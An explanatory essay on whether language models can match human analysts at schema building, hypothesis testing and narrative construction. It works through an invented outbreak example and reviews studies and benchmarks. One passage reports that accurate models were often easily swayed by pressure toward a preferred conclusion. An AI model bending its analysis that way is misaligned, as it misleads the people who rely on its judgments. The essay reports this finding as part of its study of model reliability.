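# Can language models build schemas, test hypotheses and construct narratives as well as people, and when might they?

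## What are schema building, hypothesis testing and narrative construction?

Sensemaking is turning scattered information into an explanation that someone can act on. Intelligence analysts do it with field reports, doctors do it with symptoms and test results, and people choosing a laptop do it on a smaller scale with product sheets. It begins with finding material and extracting the relevant facts. Schema building then organises those facts into a structure, such as a timeline, a set of categories or a causal diagram. Hypothesis testing means proposing rival explanations, seeking evidence that would distinguish between them, and adjusting one's confidence accordingly. Narrative construction means joining the evidence and the explanation into a coherent account for a reader, which is related to writing fiction but is a separate skill.

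Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can already search and extract information very quickly. Many people think humans are still better at the later steps. Whether that is true depends partly on what those steps involve, which researchers described in some detail long before machines could attempt them.

An invented outbreak of food poisoning makes the steps easier to follow. Guests at a Saturday wedding in a small town fall ill, and by Wednesday the public-health officer has a dozen reports on her desk, some of which contradict each other:

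1. The hospital has admitted eleven people since Sunday with fever, vomiting and diarrhoea. Nine of them attended the wedding dinner at the Station Hotel.
2. The bride's father says that the chicken was pink in the middle.
3. The hotel's chef says that it was not, and sends a temperature log.
4. The menu offered chicken or mushroom tart, with a green salad on the side.
5. A family doctor has seen two sick guests, both vegetarians.
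6. One guest ate the chicken and feels fine.
7. A waiter had a stomach upset two days before the dinner.
8. A colleague says that this waiter did not work on Saturday.
9. The local newspaper puts the number of sick guests at forty.
10. A care home has three sick residents, none of whom left the building that week.
11. The hospital laboratory finds *Salmonella* in its first four samples.
12. A wholesaler's delivery list shows salad leaves going to the hotel, the care home and a sandwich bar on Friday.

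### Finding a schema and changing it

*The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell, Stefik and colleagues, 1993) was an early and influential account of this work from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California. It defined sensemaking as searching for a representation and encoding data in it to answer a particular question. The paper used "representation" and "schema" to mean much the same thing. Its co-authors included Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, who later produced the best-known model of the whole process.

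Their main case was a Xerox team that in 1989 set out to design a general training course on laser printers. Earlier courses had grouped printers by market category, such as high or low copy volume. The new course had to teach what 21 different printers had in common, and the old categories didn't help much. The team went through four versions of a schema. The first had no place for components or for ways of failing. The second made more of these properties explicit but could not show parts within parts. The third could, but people were unsure whether a piece was a subsystem or a component, so two people might describe the same printer differently. The fourth removed the ambiguity and produced descriptions that a clustering program could compare.

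Russell and colleagues found the same cycle in every case they studied, including the planning of an algebra course and the work of a business analyst who wrote a monthly newsletter. People look for a schema that captures the features they care about, and then fill it in item by item. The researchers use "residue" to mean data that don't fit, missing data and unused parts of the schema. In response to residue, people widen the schema, or merge, split or add categories, and then start filling it in again. Once the schema covers the data well enough, they use it for their task.

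Nearly every early report in the outbreak concerns the wedding, so the officer starts with a table that has one row per wedding guest and columns for the main course and the hour of the first symptoms. Most of what she knows fits, but the three care-home residents and two of the hospital patients have no row because they weren't at the wedding. These five people are residue. She could set them aside, since a town always has a few upset stomachs. Or she could rebuild the table with one row per sick person, wherever that person ate, and a column for each ingredient and its supplier. The salad leaves would then stand out because they link the hotel to the care home, a link the first table couldn't show because it had no column for ingredients or suppliers.

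Changing a schema costs time, and Russell and colleagues treated the whole process as a problem of cost. In slightly simplified notation:

C(total) = C(schema) + C(data) + C(encoding) + C(task)

The terms are the effort needed to find a schema, find the data, put the data into the schema, and do the task the schema was for. In the printer project, the lead group spent about two months on the schemas. Three groups then spent five months reading manuals and entering what they found. Extracting and encoding the data took more than 75% of the project's time. Afterwards, with a good schema and a machine doing the clustering, the designers could consider two to three times as many properties as before.

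### From a pile of reports to an account, and back

In 2005 Pirolli and Card extended this picture to professional intelligence analysts, drawing on interviews and on sessions in which analysts thought aloud as they worked. *INVISQUE as a Tool for Intelligence Analysis* (Rooney, Attfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the result as a workflow with two large loops. In the foraging loop, the analyst searches for material and extracts information from it. In the sensemaking loop, the analyst develops an explanation that fits the evidence.

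The officer's week follows the model closely. She begins with outside sources (admissions records, phone calls and the newspaper). She puts whatever might matter into what Pirolli and Card call a "shoebox", which here holds her twelve reports. She extracts the usable pieces from each report (who fell ill, when, where they ate, and who says so) and keeps them as evidence. Here she notes that the newspaper gives no source for its figure of forty. Then she arranges the evidence in a table, which is her schema. She draws hypotheses from the table and finally presents a conclusion to the people who must act on it.

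She has three hypotheses that lead to different predictions: undercooked chicken, an infected waiter, and contaminated salad leaves. If the chicken caused the illness, guests who chose the tart should mostly be well. If the waiter did, illness should be confined to the hotel. If the leaves did, guests who skipped the salad should be well whatever else they ate. So she telephones all sixty guests and finds that 22 fell ill, most of whom stayed at home.

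| What guests ate | Guests | Fell ill | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Mushroom tart | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Salad | 44 | 21 | 48% |
| No salad | 16 | 1 | 6% |

Whether guests got sick depended heavily on whether they ate the salad and little on which main course they chose. Most of the sick guests had eaten chicken, but so had most guests overall.

The phone calls also illustrate the model's downward direction. Rooney and colleagues stress that analysts work from theory back to data as well as from data to theory. When a new theory suggests hypotheses, the analyst returns to the schema, then to the evidence already collected, and finally looks for new material. Once the officer suspects the leaves, she adds a salad column to her table. She rereads her notes on the guest who ate chicken and felt fine, and finds that he left his salad. She then asks the two patients who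 missed the wedding where they had lunch on Saturday, and both name the sandwich bar.

Pirolli later gave the testing step a mathematical form. In a 2018 talk, Pirolli, in *Human-computer sensemaking models and the challenges of incorporating artificial intelligence*, argued that people approximate Bayes' rule when they choose evidence and update hypotheses:

Pr(H | E) = Pr(E | H) × Pr(H) / Pr(E)

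Here Pr(H) is the confidence in a hypothesis before seeing the evidence E, Pr(E | H) is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true, and Pr(E) is its overall probability. Suppose that, before the phone calls, the officer is 60% confident that the chicken caused the outbreak, 25% that the waiter did and 15% that the leaves did. Then she learns of the sick care-home residents. Those cases would be a coincidence, with a chance of perhaps 5%, if the chicken or the waiter caused the outbreak, but would have a chance of perhaps 60% if the leaves did. By the rule, her confidence should now be 23% for the chicken, 9% for the waiter and 68% for the leaves.

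The same arithmetic shows how a wrong schema can keep someone from considering the right hypothesis. With only the table of guests and main courses, the officer might never think of the leaves. She would then put 71% on the chicken and 29% on the waiter. The care-home cases are equally improbable under either explanation, so she stays at 71% for the chicken. She has weighed the evidence correctly, but the true explanation isn't on her list, and updating her confidence in the other two can't add it.

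Pirolli and Card were aware of the danger. *The Sensemaking Process and Leverage Points for Analyst Technology*, Rojo's set of slides on their 2005 paper, lists ways that better tools might help analysts. One is to widen the range of hypotheses they generate, because expectations can lead people to misread data to fit an existing schema. Another is to direct more attention to evidence against a favoured explanation, since people tend to ignore such evidence.

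In the last stage, the officer has to explain to the hotel, the care home and the wholesaler what happened, in what order, and how she knows. Contaminated leaves arrived on Friday, three kitchens served them on Saturday, and people began to fall ill on Sunday. A sound account also includes what is still unresolved. Nobody has yet tested the leaves, one guest fell ill without eating salad, and two employees still disagree about the waiter. A story about pink chicken and a chef who covered it up would be more dramatic and just as coherent, but it would leave out five sick people. Narratives can also help earlier in an investigation. Rooney and colleagues watched civil servants with experience of intelligence analysis work through a practice problem, and saw them set up explanatory narratives along the way, elaborate them and check them against the documents.

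*The State of the Art in Integrating Machine Learning into Visual Analytics*, a 2018 review, calls the 2005 model the most frequently cited of its kind but reports the criticism that it remains somewhat linear despite its loops. *Iceberg Sensemaking* (2022) criticizes models in this tradition for concentrating on successful sensemaking and mostly leaving out how it fails.

### Klein's data/frame theory

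The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues, who wrote more about failure, studied people such as fire commanders, nurses and soldiers, who must work out what is happening while it happens. In their theory, a "frame" is the explanatory structure a person brings to the data, such as a story, a map or a plan. In *FOCUS*, a report for the US Army, Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007) define sensemaking as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. The process runs in both directions because the frame influences what a person notices in the first place. For example, an officer who is thinking about chicken would disregard a wholesaler's delivery list.

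One or two early facts usually serve as anchors and call up an initial frame. In the outbreak the anchors are the wedding and the pink meat, and the frame is "bad chicken at the wedding". Sieck and colleagues then distinguish six things that people do with frames:

- They elaborate a frame by filling its gaps, as when the officer asks who ate the chicken.
- They question it when something violates their expectations, as the sick vegetarians do.
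- They preserve it by explaining the awkward fact away. Perhaps the vegetarians' tart touched the chicken in the kitchen.
- They compare it with a rival, such as the contaminated leaves.
- They reframe, which means replacing the old frame with a better one.
- They seek a frame when they have none that works.

Preserving a frame is often reasonable. The officer is right to disregard the newspaper's forty, and an analyst who abandoned an explanation at every stray report would never finish. But it causes trouble when someone explains away one fact after another. *How Experts Sensemake*, an essay on the business website Commoncog that quotes Klein's papers at length, cites a 1998 study of intelligence analysts by Patterson and colleagues. When the first articles the analysts read were misleading, the rest of the analysis often went wrong too, because those articles had shaped the later searches.

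Psychologists commonly call the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes confirmation bias, and they advise people to keep an open mind. In the passages that Commoncog quotes, Klein and his co-authors disagree, arguing that a frame has to guide the search for information and that looking for contrary evidence may require a competing frame first. The Bayesian example partly supports them, because the care-home cases could not count as evidence against the chicken explanation until the officer had thought of another explanation that made them more likely. Early commitment can still be harmful, since someone who starts with the wrong explanation and never thinks of a rival stays wrong. Analysts have procedures that require them to write down several hypotheses at the start, the best known of which is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses.

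Klein's group also studied how experts differ from novices. In the first year of the Army project, twelve specialists, six experts and six novices, read situation reports one at a time and commented on what was going on. The researchers had based the reports on real incidents in Bosnia and mixed in irrelevant messages. In one scenario, a sewage problem at a refugee camp led to a cholera outbreak, which refugees then carried to a second camp. Both groups used largely the same strategies to look for connections between messages, but the experts found more connections and more often questioned the quality of the data. The novices tended to take reports at face value and were more likely to dismiss an important message as noise.

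The sample is small, and the comparison was uneven because experts usually finished one scenario in the two hours while novices finished two. Still, Klein's other cases point the same way. In one that Commoncog retells, a young sergeant on a desert exercise spots an enemy tank and reports it. A brigadier general with the same view sees the tank, knows that tanks seldom operate alone, looks where the others ought to be, and finds a whole company and then its command post. On this account, experts differ from novices mostly in knowing more about how things in their field cause one another and in having sharper expectations about what should come next. If so, sensemaking might be easier for a machine to achieve than it looks, provided that the machine has that knowledge and detects when its expectations fail.

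### Why the later steps looked harder to automate

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, from which it learns facts, phrasing and common patterns of argument. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a rule or a judge scores the attempts, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. An agent is a language model that acts in steps and uses tools such as search or code. In the outbreak, an agent could query the hospital's records, read the result and then look up the menu. A scaffold is the program around the model that divides its work, supplies the tools and combines the outputs. It might have one copy of the model extract dates from the reports while another proposes causes.

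Before such systems existed, designers of analysis software mostly divided the work between machine and user in the same way. The 2018 review of visual analytics associates foraging with machines' computing power, because there are usually far more data than a person can handle. The user then interpreted what the machine found. In the Xerox project, too, people had to choose the schema before the clustering program could do anything useful.

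In his talk, Pirolli gave the reasons as a checklist from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. Machine learning suits a task with well-defined inputs and outputs, plenty of digital examples, clear feedback, no long chains of reasoning and no need for background knowledge or for an explanation of the result. Pulling the date of first symptoms out of a hospital form meets nearly all of these conditions. Choosing the right table for the outbreak meets almost none, because there is no fixed list of possible tables and no archive of thousands of outbreaks with the best table marked. Feedback may come weeks later or never, and the explanation is what the officer has to produce for her readers. Pirolli also pointed to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal understanding, whose rungs are associations, the effects of interventions and, at the top,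 what would have happened otherwise. The officer needs the top rung when she asks whether the care-home residents would have stayed well without Friday's delivery. Pirolli concluded that for the foreseeable future AI in complex sensemaking would work alongside human specialists and not on its own.

Part of this argument is out of date because it describes systems that learn one function from labelled examples. A language model has broad background knowledge and can attempt a task for which nobody has prepared examples. The point about feedback has held up better, because reinforcement learning still depends on scoring outputs, and a schema or a narrative is harder to score than an extracted date. The time each step takes has also changed. Russell and colleagues observed that saving time at one step frees time for the others. If extraction took three-quarters of the printer team's time and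 a machine now does it in minutes, choosing a schema and weighing explanations make up most of the remaining work.

An early experiment also suggests that the steps that are hardest for people need not be the hardest for a model. In *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*, Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026) gave GPT-4, a model released in 2023, ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot. They compared its analysis with earlier work by untrained workers whom researchers had hired online. When asked for hypotheses outright, the model covered 10 of the 15 in the answer key, six of them in full detail, while the workers covered four. The workers did far better on facts, giving 17 in full detail, while the model covered six, all only partly. When the researchers made the model work step by step, it covered nine facts, five of them in full, but only three hypotheses.

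The result comes from one small puzzle and an old model, and crowd workers are an undemanding comparison group. The scoring counted how many of the listed hypotheses an analysis reached and didn't penalize wrong ones, so it measured how well the model proposed explanations but not how well it could choose between them.

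## What would human level mean here?

That experiment compared GPT-4 with untrained workers. Its answers might compare quite differently with those of a career intelligence analyst, or of a team of analysts given a month to work. Human level means performing as well as a specified group of people on a specified task under stated conditions, and changing any of these can change whether a model reaches it.

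### The people, the time and the tools

The human baseline for the GPT-4 experiment comes from *Dropping the Baton?* (Li, Manns and colleagues, 2019). Its participants were 325 crowd workers, hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website at the local minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Some of them reasoned well about area codes and cover stories. Others typed "good" where the form called for an explanation, and three of the closing narratives about the fictional plot were news articles about the 2019 bombings in Sri Lanka. A model may therefore beat the group's average only because some of the workers paid little attention.

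Professional work is a higher standard. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of work tasks from many occupations, industry professionals compared models' work with that of other professionals. They rated 47.6% of the pieces by Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 Anthropic model, as good as the human's or better, and preferred the human's work in the rest. That is close to parity with a typical professional on those tasks, but it doesn't show how models compare with the best people in a field, or with a team whose members check each other's drafts.

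Tools and time matter as much. The public-health officer in the outbreak example found the answer because she could telephone sixty guests. Neither a model nor another officer could have worked out from her twelve reports alone that salad-eaters fell ill far more often. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, described a test in 2025 in which six models wrote assessments of companies' strengths and weaknesses. The best took 10 to 15 minutes and the simpler ones less than one. A model could plausibly do better than a human analyst given a quarter of an hour, who could barely read the sources, but worse than one given a fortnight, who could interview the company's customers.

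### Average and reliable performance

Someone who depends on an analysis usually gets one attempt at it, so it matters how often a model succeeds and also whether it succeeds every time. Suppose that a model gets a case right in 70% of attempts, and that the attempts are independent. Over three attempts:

P(right at least once) = 1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97%

P(right every time) = 0.7³ ≈ 34%

Both figures describe the same model. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, reports both for current models and shows that real attempts are not independent. In its "stop" tier, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the same score on both measures, so it solved any task it solved once on all three attempts. In the "divert" tier, 11 of 13 agents solved no task on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11% of tasks. These failures tended to recur from one attempt to the next, so running such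 an agent three times and taking the majority answer would not help much.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes this consistency of outcome from consistency of method, which is whether an agent takes similar steps each time. A model's conclusions may also depend on how someone asks the question. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) reports that, of fourteen leading models tested, the most accurate under neutral conditions were often the most easily swayed by pressure towards a particular conclusion. Their average score under neutral conditions would therefore overstate their reliability.

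People's reliability on the same tasks is harder to measure, because someone who has solved a puzzle remembers the answer. Researchers can instead set the success rate in advance, as they do with time horizons, which give the length of task that a model completes 50% or 80% of the time.

### Scoring an open-ended analysis

A case with a known solution is the easiest to score. Intelligence instructors have invented many such cases for training. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on three of them. In one, Sign of the Crescent, a plan for three simultaneous attacks is hidden in 41 reports, 16 of which are irrelevant. For two of the cases, the researchers removed from the answer key everything the reports stated openly, so that a model couldn't do well by copying.

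Somebody still has to decide whether an answer matches the key. Software can compare the two texts with little effort, but Yousuf and colleagues found that it could hardly tell a right answer from a wrong one. On BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, a model's account of a case called Atlantic Storm scored 0.81 against the correct solution, 0.81 against the solution to a different case, and 0.79 against random text. A count of shared words did better, with 0.34 for the correct solution and 0.23 and 0.16 for the other two texts. In *CyberThreat-Eval*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) also object to word-overlap scores in cyber security, because they don't measure whether a report contains details that an analyst can use.

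Human scorers avoid that problem, but any faults in the answer key still affect their scores. The key for the 2019 crowd experiment includes a scene, unsupported by the documents, in which a terrorist visits the New York Stock Exchange and sabotages a drinks machine a few days before the attack. A careful analyst would leave it out and lose marks, so Li and colleagues reduced the official story to six facts before they scored anyone. Scorers who follow a key also give no credit for a sound explanation that its author didn't think of. If they count only matches, they reward guessing, since a list of every large building in New York would include the stock exchange.

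When an analysis includes a prediction, later events can replace the answer key, as in forecasting tournaments. Nobody has to write the right answer in advance, and a forecaster can't find it in old training material. But the wait may be long, and many questions about causes and motives never get a definite answer. A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether a probability was reasonable. If the officer puts 68% on the salad leaves and they turn out to be clean, she may still have reasoned well, and someone who reasoned badly might be right by luck. It takes a long series of predictions to separate skill from luck, and even then the score measures only the conclusions, not the schemas or narratives behind them.

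For those, researchers often ask experts to compare two pieces of work without knowing who produced them. It is difficult to keep the experts from guessing. *GDPval* notes in a footnote that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude tended to write in the first person and that Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Claude Opus 4.1 also did especially well on formatting and appearance, so it may have won some comparisons for reasons that had little to do with analysis.

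Experts also disagree with each other. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), three financial analysts each compared pairs of grading rubrics for 45 research questions. All three reached the same verdict on only 23 questions, though a majority agreed on 44. The analysts judged rubrics, not finished reports, but there is little reason to expect more agreement about reports, which are longer and less uniform.

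### The American intelligence standards

A shared rubric is meant to reduce such disagreement. US intelligence agencies have one in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) introduced in 2007 after the attacks of September 2001 and the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The version in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine standards of "tradecraft", which apply quite naturally to the outbreak:

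| Tradecraft standard | What the officer's report would need |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality of sources | A note that the newspaper gives no source for its forty cases |
| Express uncertainty | A stated likelihood for the leaves, and the reasons for it |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgments | The 22 illnesses kept apart from the inference about their cause |
| Analyse alternatives | An assessment of the chicken and the waiter, and what would make either more likely |
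| Show relevance to the reader | What the hotel, the care home and the wholesaler should do |
| Argue clearly and logically | The conclusion first, with the guest who fell ill without eating salad |
| Explain changes of judgment | Why the officer no longer favours the chicken |
| Make accurate judgments | A definite conclusion, even at the risk of being wrong |
| Use visual material where it helps | The table of who ate what |

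The directive also defines words for probability. "Likely" means 55–80%, "unlikely" 20–45% and "very unlikely" 5–20%. After the care-home cases, the officer would call the leaves a likely cause (68%), the chicken an unlikely one (23%) and the waiter a very unlikely one (9%). Readers can then compare her words with later test results, which they couldn't do if she had written that the leaves "may well" be responsible.

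Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI rating scale issues abound*, describes the rating scale that evaluators use to apply the standards. They rate most standards from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent), but label accuracy "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned" instead of giving it a number. If an evaluator adds up the other eight scores, a report that gets 0 for logic and 3 for everything else totals 21 out of 24. Van Gelder also warns of box-ticking, in which a tired evaluator checks that a report has a passage on assumptions without judging whether it names the right ones. This could favour language models, which readily produce the expected headings and phrases.

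Van Gelder worked with a team that tested how consistently people apply the scale. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) trained 15 humanities postgraduates for two hours and had each score the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). It was 0.37 for a single rater, which counts as poor, 0.61 for the average of three and 0.90 for the average of fifteen. Dropping the standard on visual material raised the figure for three raters to 0.76. Intelligence officers might agree more than these raters did, but real reports would also be harder to judge. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters, so a comparison between a model and a person deserves little weight if it rests on one expert's marks.

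Agreement doesn't establish that the highest-scoring reports are the most accurate, a question Marcoci and colleagues left for later research. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, the psychologists Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue that the profession's norms grew out of the views of prominent insiders and have only a loose basis in the science of judgment. They also suggest that some accepted practices make analysis worse. If they are right, a model could match professionals on the rubric but not in accuracy, or in accuracy but not on the rubric. There is also still no settled way to check whether a model complies with the directive. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* lists this as an open research question from a US Air Force intelligence unit.

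### GPT-4 and the crowd workers

The comparison between GPT-4 and the crowd used an answer key to score whether an analysis mentioned each item and, separately, whether it gave the details. For example, an analysis that linked two suspects financially counted as mentioning a fact about cheques, but not as giving its details, because it left out the banks and the account number.

| | Crowd workers | GPT-4, whole analysis | GPT-4, step by step |
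|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses covered, out of 15 | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Hypotheses covered fully | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Facts covered | 17 | 6 | 9 |
| Facts covered fully | 17 | 0 | 5 |

In the first two columns, people collect the facts and machines work out what they mean, which is the reverse of the usual view. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that people might lead the gathering of facts while the model synthesises them.

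However, the crowd and GPT-4 had different tasks. The workers in 2019 were asked to name the place where a bomb would go off, not to give a range of hypotheses. GPT-4 was asked to propose several hypotheses, but in the whole-analysis condition it didn't list its supporting facts, so the scorers could count only those it mentioned. Each side therefore did worst on something it hadn't been told to produce. The step-by-step condition is closer to what the workers did, and there GPT-4 was behind on facts and slightly behind on hypotheses. It led only when it could see the whole case and answer in its own way.

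The crowd's 17 facts are also hard to reconcile with the original experiment. The workers had five steps: choosing relevant documents, extracting facts, sorting them by possible target, picking the likeliest target and writing the story. Groups of workers handled each step, and many saw only one document or a few facts at a time. In the 2019 study, Li and colleagues reported that workers recovered only about half of the 19 key facts in the extraction step, which they called the hardest for the crowd. The figure of 17 may come from pooling several crowds' work, but the later paper doesn't explain it. If the lower figure is the fair one, GPT-4's nine facts roughly match the crowd's, and there is little reason left to put people in charge of gathering facts.

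No crowd that worked from its own earlier output found the target, which was the New York Stock Exchange. One chose the terrorists' apartment in Queens, another New York State and a third Springfield, Virginia. None of them had extracted any facts about the stock exchange, so it wasn't on the list of candidates that later workers weighed. When other workers received the correct facts and the correct target, they wrote a coherent account that included all six key points. The crowd's low score is therefore partly due to how the researchers divided the work, and a single attentive person with all the documents might have done better.

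The workers and GPT-4 may also have been given different documents. The workers started with fifteen, five of which were deliberate distractions, while GPT-4 received ten. If those were the ten relevant ones, GPT-4's task didn't include filtering out the distractions.

Yousuf and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion about models of the same generation. Their Sign of the Crescent case appears to be the source of the crowd's puzzle, since both have the same stock exchange, hour of attack and New Jersey carpet shop full of explosives. They found that GPT-4 and four other models organised and summarised the reports well but missed the hidden story. No model guessed, for instance, that a ship in the reports might carry a dangerous cargo. The results probably differ partly because Yousuf and colleagues used a larger and noisier set of documents, and partly because of the scoring. The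 other team counted the hypotheses that GPT-4 mentioned, with no reported penalty for wrong ones, while Yousuf and colleagues looked for a single connected account of what the reports left unsaid. They added that early trials of OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before answering, went much better.

### Comparisons with trained analysts

Neither experiment included trained intelligence analysts, and no published study appears to have compared them with a current model on the same case. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey from July, reports that evaluation by human analysts "remains largely absent" from its field. Analysts may still be better at the later steps, as is often claimed, but for intelligence work the evidence comes from experience and studies of older models.

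Researchers have also built tests for related professions. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) assesses research agents' investment reports on several dimensions, including qualitative rigour and quantitative forecasting. But investment analysts can work from company accounts and market prices, and their subjects seldom use false identities, so an agent's score in finance may be weak evidence of how well it would do in intelligence analysis.

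## Can language models build schemas?

The public-health officer in the outbreak example began with a table of wedding guests and their main courses, and later rebuilt it around ingredients and suppliers. Filling in the first table took care but little imagination. Choosing it took some experience, because she had to know that listing who ate what is a common way to start investigating an outbreak. If no familiar table had fitted the facts, she would have had to invent one. A language model could be good at applying a schema it has been given but poor at choosing or inventing one, so each ability needs separate evidence.

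Psychologists make a similar distinction. In *The Schema Spectrum*, Samiei, Precup and Richards combine several older theories into three processes. In integration, new information fits an existing schema and a person stores it quickly. In assimilation, the information fits only partly, and the person alters it to suit the schema. For example, European readers of an indigenous North American story about seal hunting later remembered the characters as fishing or sailing. In accommodation, the information doesn't fit, and the person changes the schema or makes a new one, which takes longer. A child who calls every furry four-legged animal a dog, for example, has to do this after hearing one meow.

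Samiei and colleagues see parallels in language models. A model handles new information in its prompt well when that information resembles its training data. When the two conflict, it may keep only the parts that fit what it learned before, or make up details that fit better. The researchers compare accommodation to fine-tuning, further training that changes the model's weights. Read strictly, this comparison would mean that a model in everyday use can apply and choose schemas but not invent them, because its weights stay fixed. Results from 2026 make that hard to believe, at least for simple games.

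### Applying a schema and recognising a familiar one

The most detailed evidence on sorting texts is from 2024. Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *On Classification with Large Language Models in Cultural Analytics*, collected ten tasks from research on literature and culture. They gave three language models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, a description of each task and ten labelled examples. They compared the results with those of classifiers, programs that they had trained on between about 200 and 4,200 labelled examples per task. Nine of the tasks have a score for accuracy:

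| Task | Best prompted model | Best trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Folktales, by 70 traditional types | 83.8% | 61.6% |
| Machines described as alive or not | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| Novels, by five genres | 72.4% | 74.1% |
| Stream of consciousness or not | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| A character's emotion | 37.3% | 40.2% |
| Narrative or not | 87.5% | 93.3% |
| "Technological strangeness" or not | 76.1% | 87.9% |
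| Haiku or another kind of poem | 81.3% | 99.2% |
| Stories recalled, imagined or retold | 41.2% | 68.2% |

The tenth task was to estimate how much time passes in a passage of fiction. The models' answers correlated with the human estimates at 0.49, while the classifiers' answers correlated with them at 0.78.

Bamman and colleagues concluded that the models did well on widely known categories, such as westerns, and worse on those that researchers had recently devised. "Technological strangeness", for instance, is a label from a study of how science fiction introduces invented machines. This explanation doesn't account for haiku, which are an old form. The last row of the table is also an odd test of applying a schema, because its labels record how each story came about rather than what a reader would notice in it. Nobody can describe the boundary between those categories in advance, so no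 prompt could have explained it. People given ten examples might have done just as badly, but the study didn't test people. It does show that a short description and ten examples were a poor substitute for hundreds of examples when the category was unfamiliar.

A second experiment came closer to testing whether GPT-4o could build a schema. The researchers replaced the names of the categories with numbers, gave the model as many labelled texts as would fit, and asked what distinguished the groups. For haiku it listed brevity and images from nature, much as literary scholars had. For the emotions it picked up accidental features of the sample, associating joy with "mentions of specific names" and anticipation with references to royalty. It also failed to say anything useful about what separated the folktale types when it had only labelled examples, although it had sorted the same tales with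 84% accuracy when given descriptions of the types.

GPT-4o's success with haiku may also be less impressive than it looks, because its training data surely included writing about haiku. It may have recognised the form and repeated what people usually write about it. Bamman and colleagues acknowledge that such prior knowledge makes it hard to tell what a model found in the data. Recognition is still useful, and the officer relied on it when she drew up her first table, but it helps only when a suitable schema already exists.

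The same problem affected ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers shouldn't help. But the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, found signs that models had seen many similar puzzles (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In one test, it gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or any colours, yet the model's reasoning described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the correct solutions, so a new puzzle may closely resemble ones the model was trained on.

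### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with games that have no instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing happens between its turns. The prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game and should try to win, so the model has to discover what the keys do, which objects matter and what counts as winning.

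The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and the designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. Players need only basic ideas that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist, collide and fall. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine the rules learned so far. To check that two games were really different, the designers asked whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. The 110 private games are harder than the 25 public ones and use mostly different rules.

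The score depends on how few actions a player needs. If *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* the number the model took, the score for a completed level is:

S = (h / a)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. (There is a small bonus for beating the baseline, but it can't make up for levels the model didn't finish.) Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels:

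Game score = (1×S₁ + 2×S₂ + 3×S₃ + 4×S₄ + 5×S₅) / 15

In a five-level game, a model that clears the first three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. If it used twice as many actions as the human on each of those levels, it would score 10%. A model can therefore make some progress and still have a very low total score. If every game had five levels, a model that cleared only the first level of each, with about 3.7 times the human number of actions, would score 0.5% overall.

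For the human comparison, the Foundation recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco and let ten people try each game. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The often-repeated statement that humans can solve 100% of the games refers to this threshold, though six or more people solved many of them. The baseline for a level is roughly the median among those who completed it. Matching the baseline therefore means matching people who succeeded, and a typical member of the public would score well below 100%.

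### Scores from March to November 2026

No leading model reached 1% at the release. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic also stayed below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Scores then rose very quickly:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score on private games |
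|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

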